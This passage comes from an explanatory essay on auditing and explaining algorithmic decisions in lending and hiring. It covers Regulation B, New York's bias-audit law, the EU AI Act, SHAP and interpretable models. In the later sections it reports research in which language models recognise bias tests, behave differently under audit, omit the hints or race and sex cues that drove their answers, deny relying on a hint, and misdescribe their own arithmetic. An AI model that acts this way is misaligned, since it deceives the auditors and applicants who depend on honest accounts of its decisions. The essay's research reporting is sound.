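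NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from a consumer-law organisation, replies that Congress had *Griggs* in mind, since the Senate and House committee reports both endorsed its approach. Federal agencies then accepted that approach for decades under administrations of both parties. The Bureau seems to have the stronger argument on wording, because the credit law is less explicit about effects than the housing law, which the Supreme Court read to cover disparate impact in 2015. But its critics seem to be right about the history, since it would be strange for Congress to amend the act several times without correcting such a basic mistake by its regulators.

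A court will have to decide. In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and another advocacy group sued to overturn the rule, joined by BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination. The plaintiffs also say that the Bureau failed to answer serious objections and allowed only 32 days for comment. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and expects an appeal whoever wins.

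### A model has no motive

Losing the ability to bring disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, matters more in cases against models than in cases against people. If a loan officer refuses more Black applicants because he distrusts them, a claimant can try to prove it from his messages, his colleagues' testimony or the way he treated similar white customers. But a model might refuse more of them because it has learned that people from certain colleges default more often. In that case there is no such motive to prove, and the engineers may not have known what the model would do.

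Under the old Regulation B, a rejected applicant could start by showing a disparity and win by showing that another model would meet the lender's needs with a smaller one. Rerunning and retraining the model can identify the input responsible and produce that alternative. The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for race, but only if somebody "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm a group, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. An expert could now prove that one input causes the entire disparity and that removing it costs the lender nothing, and the applicant could still lose because nobody intended the disparity.

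She could argue that the lender formed the intent to discriminate later, when it saw the results and kept the model. The Labor Department left some room for this argument when it repealed its disparate-impact rules, saying that unequal outcomes may still help prove intentional discrimination. But proving that the lender knew of a harmful effect may not be enough to prove that it intended that effect. She may not even be able to prove what the lender knew if it tested the model under its lawyers' direction, because the results may be privileged. Both National Law Review articles advise employers to keep such analyses privileged.

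In some cases, the code may prove disparate treatment more clearly than any witness could, such as when a model uses race directly or an engineer adds a deduction for women. Swapping the names on applications might also persuade a court that a system treats Black applicants worse because of their race. Disparate-impact law was made for the hard cases, where the model never sees race and nobody intended the outcome.

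Much of that law is still in force. The EEOC's change in priorities did not end Mobley's race claim under Title VII. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages as well as tenancies, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact rule. NCLC points to strong state laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. State officials can also investigate models, as Massachusetts did with Earnest.

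For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the outcome may now depend on where the applicant lives. She can still ask a court to reject the Bureau's reading of the federal act, since courts do not have to defer to it. In Mississippi, which NCLC identifies as the only state without a credit discrimination statute, that may be her only way to challenge a model that nobody designed to exclude her.

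## Who is allowed to examine a decision system, and how closely?

Only the people who sue can examine a decision system through a lawsuit, and sometimes even they can't. For example, privilege kept Workday's bias tests from the job applicants suing the company. Some laws let people examine a system without suing. Depending on the law, these people may be regulators, auditors paid by the company, rejected applicants or anyone with a web browser, and they may see as little as a table of percentages or as much as the source code.

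### What each kind of access can show

An investigator with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets her examine the code, the parameters and the internal computations. The table adds three other kinds of access and shows what someone who suspects a hiring program of unfairly rejecting people from one group could learn from each.

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
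|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The selection rates that the company reports | Whether the figures are right, and why the rates differ |
| Black-box access | Whether changing one fact about an applicant changes the result | What happens with inputs nobody tried, and whom the employer actually rejected |
| Decision data with outcomes | Whom the employer accepted, and how they did in the job | How the rejected applicants would have done, and often which input made the difference |
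| White-box access | Which calculation produced a score | Why people built it that way, and what they knew |
| Development records | What people chose, tested and worried about | Whether the finished program behaves as the records describe |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Training data and methods are only suggestive of how a model will behave, because the same data can produce models that behave very differently. Black-box access lets an auditor test the finished model that will score the applicants. The company doesn't have to hand over its trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse the same test on a competitor's product.

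Human recruiters can change how they decide when they know an auditor is watching, and an automated system can also behave differently under audit. Cen and Alur go too far in writing that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. A company could route the auditor's queries to a different model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Vohra and Ravikiran found that language models often recognise an obvious bias test.

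Casper and colleagues object more generally that a finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but usually can't prove that one doesn't. They give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only talk to it can report only that it didn't pander in the conversations she tried. If she can also look inside and finds no sign that it represents whether a user is conservative or liberal, she has better grounds for thinking it won't pander in other conversations. With black-box access, she also can't test the system's parts separately. If a filter corrects a biased model's answers, she sees only the corrected answers and won't know how the model would answer without the filter.

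The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests provide no evidence of intentions or good practice, and Casper and colleagues don't want auditors to stop running them. They differ mainly over how often auditors need more than these tests. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, partly because an audit can't be standardized if it depends on the details of every system.

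Development records matter most when someone has to answer for a choice. Around 2017, according to Cen and Alur, one of the formulas that ranked posts on Facebook gave an emotional reaction, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights in 2017 could have asked why a reaction counted for more than a like, even if she could not have predicted the consequences. In Robodebt, a test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the averaging, but only the department's files could show that its lawyers had warned against it.

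Companies worry that auditors will leak what they see. When Google lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it said there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google is partly right about learned models, because their code may show only how the company trained them. But that doesn't justify refusing access to everything else. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or giving them a secure room on its premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that penalize disclosure.

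### What outsiders can learn about an official

Freedom-of-information laws give people access to public bodies' documents. A request to a welfare agency might produce its manuals, its refusal rates and some of its caseworkers' emails. It can't produce a reason that nobody wrote down, and an American agency doesn't have to create a new document to answer a request. The federal act also lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice that came before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. The exempt papers may therefore be the best evidence of why officials made the decision.

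When agencies refuse requests about software, they tend to cite another exemption, the one for trade secrets and confidential business information. The Supreme Court broadened it in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with a vendor's program may therefore still be able to refuse requests, but on a different ground. Still, records requests have produced COMPAS scores for every defendant assessed in Broward County over two years, and the British government's own bias findings on its fraud model. Equally systematic records of how individual caseworkers judge cases would be hard to get, because usually nobody has kept any.

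A duty to give reasons makes an official write an explanation that might not otherwise exist. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that someone who decides to end a person's welfare payments must state the reasons and the evidence relied on. The claimant can then dispute the evidence, but she still can't easily check whether the stated reason was the real one.

Neither kind of law usually helps a job applicant rejected by a private company. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, points out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among their human reviewers. An applicant who asks to be assessed by a person instead of a program therefore has no figures on that person's bias.

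### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least test for disparate impact.

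The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, so an audit could meet every requirement without testing the age claim against Workday. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the published ratio would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue under another one.

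For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can miss bias because it leaves out the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the official ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 18 men and 2 women, the ratio for interviews is 2% ÷ 18%, or about 0.11.

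### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence supported. Two employers could run the same software on the same applications, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Employers assess this weight themselves, and applicants can't see it.

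Few employers decided they needed to publish anything. Gaebler and colleagues, citing Groves and colleagues, report only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell spent up to half an hour per employer searching websites and job listings for audits in the autumn of 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

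The researchers found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but nobody knows how many of those were breaking the law. An employer in that group may not use such software, may have decided that the rules don't cover it, may have sent its notices by email, or may have put the audit in a footer that two students failed to find. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. The researchers call this problem "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

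Employers also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the penalty for a year without an audit, which is $547,500 at the highest rate of $1,500 a day. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to the Cornell study's account of the interviews, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths threshold. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. The best explanation is probably that employers published the flattering audits, though the researchers say their data can't prove it.

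### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies before the old versions were gone.

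At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's nine in 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%, and the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. The low ratios all appeared when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

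Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 40 applicants left the question blank. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were women whom it selected, women would have a higher selection rate than men. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

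Auditors of lenders fill in missing data by estimating race from surnames and addresses, but Cen and Alur note that the city's rules forbid such estimates. The rules do allow an auditor to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who run a company that sells these audits, object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that this can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders almost automatically, given the city's population. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a ratio based on four people means very little, but the same groups will be missing every year unless somebody pools the data.

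Employers that use the same tool can pool their data and share one audit, so an employer's published figures may include few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. If JetBlue sets a higher pass mark than the others, the shared figures won't show how JetBlue's own applicants fare.

When an employer lacks enough real data, the auditor can use test data instead, and 16% of the reports did. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, whatever the tool does. The rules require the auditor to explain where test data came from, but set no standard for how realistic they must be.

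An auditor may never test the software directly. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish auditors who test a system themselves from those who check the company's evidence about its own tests. Their firm audits hiring tools under the New York law, using a procedure based on checking the company's evidence. They argue that this can make the auditor more independent, since people who run tests are badly placed to judge the quality of those tests. They admit that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random and run them in full alongside the developers and auditors, which would give regulators some chance of catching a company that had submitted misleading data.

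### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the comptroller's staff examined the same companies' audits and identified at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own written procedure for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

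Those 17 possible violations are unproven, but the sample probably makes the employers look better than they are. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits. The city had therefore checked only employers that were at least trying to comply.

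The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, to complain an applicant would have to know that software had screened her, that the rules covered it and that the employer had published no audit.

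The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of tools. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm also sells bias audits, report that the department declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Its attitude may have changed since. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. But the warning covers the department's work in general, and hiring software is a small part of that.

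### Regulators' access in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators can see much more than New York's auditors can. The Act treats many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and criminal justice as high-risk. Their makers must keep technical documentation and build the systems to log events automatically. National regulators can demand the documentation and the training and testing data.

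Source code is harder to get. A regulator must give reasons for requesting it and must need it to check compliance. The regulator must also have already tried tests based on the data and documents, or found them inadequate. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documentation too. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the regulator to organise a test of the system. Journalists and rejected applicants have none of these powers.

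This order of steps seems reasonable for learned models but less so for a program like MiDAS, because anyone checking it would want to read its rules first. The Act probably would not cover such a program anyway, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Some of the software that did the most harm in welfare offices might therefore fall outside the Act.

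The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for these uses until December 2027. For now, a European regulator that wants to inspect a hiring model must rely mostly on data-protection and equality law.

The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike many older rules, this right covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it too may be of little use before December 2027.

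### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

People in the EU already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. Someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. But companies and courts disagreed for years about how much explanation companies had to give.

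The Court of Justice gave its fullest answer in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet said its methods were a trade secret, and the dispute went through a regulator and several courts.

The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed after three years at the same address instead of one.

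Such an answer amounts to a rerun test that the company performs for the customer. It would be more useful than most refusal letters because it can be checked against the model. But the company chooses which fact to change, and may prefer to mention the address rather than the postcode. One person's result also can't show whether the model treats a whole group worse.

The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court said a country could not settle the question in advance for every case. Eric Loomis got no such review in Wisconsin when he challenged his COMPAS score, which was calculated by a secret method.

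### Notices instead of audits in Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the broadest American law on automated decisions. It would have required companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system at least once a year. The attorney general could have demanded the assessments. After businesses objected, the legislature postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect.

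The replacement applies from January 2027 and drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly assessments. Companies must still tell people when such a system helps make an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, the person can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

Rights like these would have helped the woman in the housing-benefit example, but they do much less about a fault that shows up only across thousands of people. If a hiring model rejects an applicant for a career gap, she may learn that the gap counted against her, but not that half of her group has one. The yearly assessment would have required the company to look for that pattern and record what it found.

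Other states are moving towards notices. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective in October 2027, under which employers must tell applicants what a tool is for, what data it uses and where the data came from, but don't have to audit the tool. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to give the main reasons for a rejection, but legislators removed that requirement. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily. Illinois went further by banning the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment. It also requires notices, but by June 2026 the state had postponed the rules on what they must contain.

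### Public registers

People can't ask for the records of a system they have never heard of. Amsterdam and Helsinki started publishing registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch and British governments have since created national ones. A typical entry describes what a system does, what data it uses and whom to contact. The EU's AI Act will add a database of high-risk systems, with a section for policing and migration that is closed to the public.

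A journalist or a lawyer can use a register to find the right office, but it has the usual weaknesses of a published summary, and an agency may leave out its most controversial system. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. The state comptroller has reviewed the arrangement and made recommendations. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are disclosing more tools or just buying more.

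### Proofs that keep the model secret

Outsiders can use cryptography to check certain claims about a model without seeing it. The simplest method is a commitment. Before using a model, the vendor runs the model file and a random string through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the model, and changing a single number in the file would change the fingerprint. If a court later obtains the model in confidence, it can check that the vendor hasn't replaced it since publishing the fingerprint.

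A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor prove a statement about the committed model without showing the model to anyone. In one simple design, the vendor scrambles the whole calculation and locks it in two parts, and the person checking picks one at random to open. Each part looks like noise by itself, but a vendor with a false claim can't get both parts right, so it has at most an even chance of passing one check. Its chance of passing 20 checks, with fresh scrambling each time, is at most about one in a million. Modern versions compress the whole proof into a single short file.

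An employer could use such a proof to show a rejected applicant that the committed model gave her 15 points and would have given anyone with the same answers the same score. This would address Kroll and colleagues' concern that an organisation may not have applied the rule it published. A vendor could also prove to an auditor, without revealing its model, that the model has an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on a given set of 10,000 applications. The vendor could not fake the calculation.

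But somebody has to vouch for the 10,000 applications. If the vendor invented them, the proof would be valid but worthless, like the New York audit that used random scores. A regulator could solve this by supplying the applications itself and keeping them secret until the vendor had committed to a model. The proof also covers only what the model did with the information it received. It can't show that the applicant had a career gap, or that a manager didn't reject her before looking at the score.

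Another obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. This hardly matters for a scorecard, but it is a serious expense for a large language model that reads thousands of CVs.

Someone must first decide which property the vendor has to prove. For example, the Australian government could have attached a valid proof to every Robodebt demand, showing that the program had averaged that person's income exactly as officials had instructed.

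## Have opaque learned models erased the inspectability advantage?

An auditor can have every file a vendor owns and still not know why its model rejected someone. That threatens the original argument for programs, which was that an investigator can inspect them in ways she can't inspect a mind. But "inspect" can mean at least three things: reading the rule that turns facts into a decision, testing how the system behaves when the facts change, or tracing what inside the system caused a particular decision. Some systems allow all three, and others only one.

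### From a scorecard to a language model

Anyone can read a points-based scorecard, test it by hand and trace a difference in scores to its cause. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a five-line scorecard that estimates the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, to whom no other line applies, scores 2, an estimated risk of 73.1%. A 41-year-old with the same record scores 0, an estimated risk of 26.9%, and the difference is due entirely to age.

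Lenders and agencies often use boosted trees. A computer builds a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions ending in a number. It fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, then adds up the numbers to get a score. A person can read any one tree, but 500 trees with eight endings each contain 4,000 small rules, and the same input may appear in hundreds of them. Testing is still easy, because the same facts always produce the same score. Software can also trace a decision by listing the ending that an applicant reached in every tree. Those 500 numbers add up exactly to her score, but this complete account of the decision would be almost useless to her.

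A large language model contains billions of numbers, none of which is by itself a rule about applicants. An investigator can test the model by altering a CV and seeing whether the decision changes. But she would learn nothing from reading the numbers, and tracing a decision through them would require a research project.

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, separated three causes of opacity that people tend to confuse: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of learned models. COMPAS, the risk score in the Broward County dispute, was opaque because its owner kept it secret. Rudin thinks people could have understood it if the company had published it. The home-care program in Arkansas baffled the officials in charge of it, although its designer could work out a case by hand. A court order can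 deal with secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but neither helps much with scale and complexity, because even the engineers who trained a language model can't read it.

### Does anyone need the unreadable model?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often accept this kind of opacity without gaining accuracy. She finds that complicated models often predict no better than simple ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past arrests. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that a computer derived from the Broward County data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS with its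 137 questions.

A lawyer reading the list can see within seconds that it treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman, and can object. The list also requires fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for error. Rudin points out that typing errors in COMPAS forms sometimes affected bail decisions. If clerks enter 1% of answers incorrectly, about 75% of forms with 137 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three answers.

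Matching COMPAS is a low bar, though, because by Rudin's account experts designed it without machine learning. Boosted trees would be a fairer comparison, and Rudin has some evidence on that too. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results also helped her team fix the data, which improved the predictions more than changing methods did.

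But a small loss of accuracy can matter to whoever bears it. The fairer version of Upstart's lending model might have cut expected profits, and a readable model could do the same. It could also hurt borrowers whom only the more flexible model would have recognised as safe. "Readable" is also a vague standard. Someone can read every line of a 200-line scorecard and still struggle to follow the whole. Rudin accepts that no single definition fits every field.

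Her argument is also weaker for text, because turning a CV into a table loses information. Researchers have trained language models with far fewer internal connections, which makes their workings easier to follow. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such models perform worse and would have to be impractically large to make up the difference.

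Rudin suggests banning an unreadable model from high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one does equally well. As a weaker alternative, she would make sellers of unreadable models report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. The weaker proposal is easy to defend, since a seller that never tried a readable model can't know what its model adds.

### Dividing the blame for a score

Organisations that keep a complicated model often explain its decisions with a feature-attribution method, which divides a score among the inputs. One of the best known, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

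Suppose a lender's model takes 5 points off a typical score for a new job, 10 for high debts and 35 for both together. For an applicant with both, SHAP divides the 35 points between the two facts by adding them in each possible order and averaging the results. If the job comes first, it accounts for 5 points and the debts for the other 30. If the debts come first, they account for 10 and the job for 25.

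new job: (5 + 25) ÷ 2 = 15

high debts: (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20

The shares add up to the 35 points she lost. The simpler method of changing one fact at a time gives 25 for the job and 30 for the debts, a total of 55. Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. If a letter tells her that she lost 20 points because of her debts, she may expect to gain 20 by paying them off, when she would gain 30.

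Two versions of SHAP can even disagree about whether an input mattered at all. The employer's formula, for example, gave applicants 25 points, or 15 if they had a career gap. The two groups were the same size, and a fifth of Group A and half of Group G had gaps, so the average score was 21.5. A woman from Group G with a gap scored 15, or 6.5 below average. An analyst wants to divide those 6.5 points between her gap and her group. The application form records her group, but the formula ignores it.

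One version fills in the missing facts about her from the whole pool of applicants. Changing her group never changes the score, so it assigns all 6.5 points to the gap. The other version fills in the missing facts from people who resemble her. Once her membership in Group G is included, the expected score is 20, because half of that group have gaps. This version assigns 5.75 points to the gap and 0.75 to her group.

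The second answer would be a bad explanation to send her, because the formula doesn't use her group. Rudin warns of this problem with the example of a risk score that uses criminal history but not race. A second model that imitates the score well might produce the explanation that someone is predicted to be arrested because he is Black. An auditor might still want the second answer, because it shows that belonging to Group G predicts a lower score. The danger is that a company that can choose the method after seeing the results can choose its reasons, so a regulator could require it to choose beforehand. Anyone who can rerun the model can also check a stated reason by changing that input and seeing how the score changes.

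### Can a language model explain itself?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like the explanation that boosted trees can't give. To test whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, researchers add a cue to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

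In an early experiment of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on a new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, which justified whichever option they had picked.

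Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They put a suggested answer, or hint, into the question and checked whether the models acknowledged it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. On a different test, other researchers got 59% from DeepSeek-R1 and 7% from a related model without the same training in reasoning. This training seems to help, but the rate depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that relied on a hint but wrote that they had seen none.

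These tests may be too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that any short explanation has to leave something out. That is a reasonable defence of an answer to a logic puzzle, but a poor one of a hiring decision if the omitted factor is the applicant's race.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for missing factors of that sort in hiring, lending and university admissions. They had one language model read 30 applications for each task and propose features that might sway a decision. Software then produced two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and sent them to seven models. If a feature changed decisions more often in one direction than the other, the researchers checked the reasoning wherever the decision had flipped. They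 reported a bias as unmentioned if at most 30% of those responses cited the feature.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, usually without citing gender or race. Most effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for members of minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. The search also found preferences that a civil-rights auditor might never have tested for. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language.

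Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by secretly instructing a model to be biased, and the method detected 34 of 40 planted biases. It can find only the features that a person or model proposes. It may also miss bias in a model that mentions everything. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' race or sex, sometimes only to call it irrelevant, and the method counted that as a mention even if race or sex had still affected the decision.

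Karvonen and Marks got a starker result with Claude Sonnet 4. They examined 63 CVs on which the model's interview decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found that none of its reasoning mentioned either. Newer models may do better than any of these, but a written rationale shouldn't count as a record of how a decision was made until somebody has tested it.

### Are people any better at explaining themselves?

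The evidence that people misreport their reasons is much older. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

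In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

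The experiment closest to a job interview used a film of a teacher with a European accent. Half the students saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They insisted that these had made them dislike him, when their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of the accent. A manager could make the same mistake in an interview and sincerely write "poor communication skills" on the form.

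Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices mainly by inferring what would plausibly cause them, much as an observer would. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The study is also an unusual case, since the stockings were identical and people had no good reason for their choice. A recruiter choosing between two different CVs may well know some of his reasons.

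*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested people's explanations of their choices more directly. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and in some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They noticed only 26% of the time, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. Those who didn't notice went on to explain why they had preferred a face they had rejected. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the test with jam and tea at a market. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenter swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

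Neither a recruiter's stated reasons nor a language model's should be taken on trust, but an investigator can do more to check the model's. The stocking study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but it can't show that position influenced any particular shopper, because nobody could have the same shopper choose afresh with the pairs rearranged. Arcuschin and colleagues could run almost exactly that kind of repeat trial on a language model, using a loan application, thousands of times. However, Barez and colleagues note that developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to hide what drives its answers. They also argue that looking inside a model is permissible in a way that scanning a recruiter's brain is not.

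### Looking inside

Researchers can sometimes tell that a model's explanation is wrong by examining its internal computation. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a table of rough sums, such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". But when asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one.

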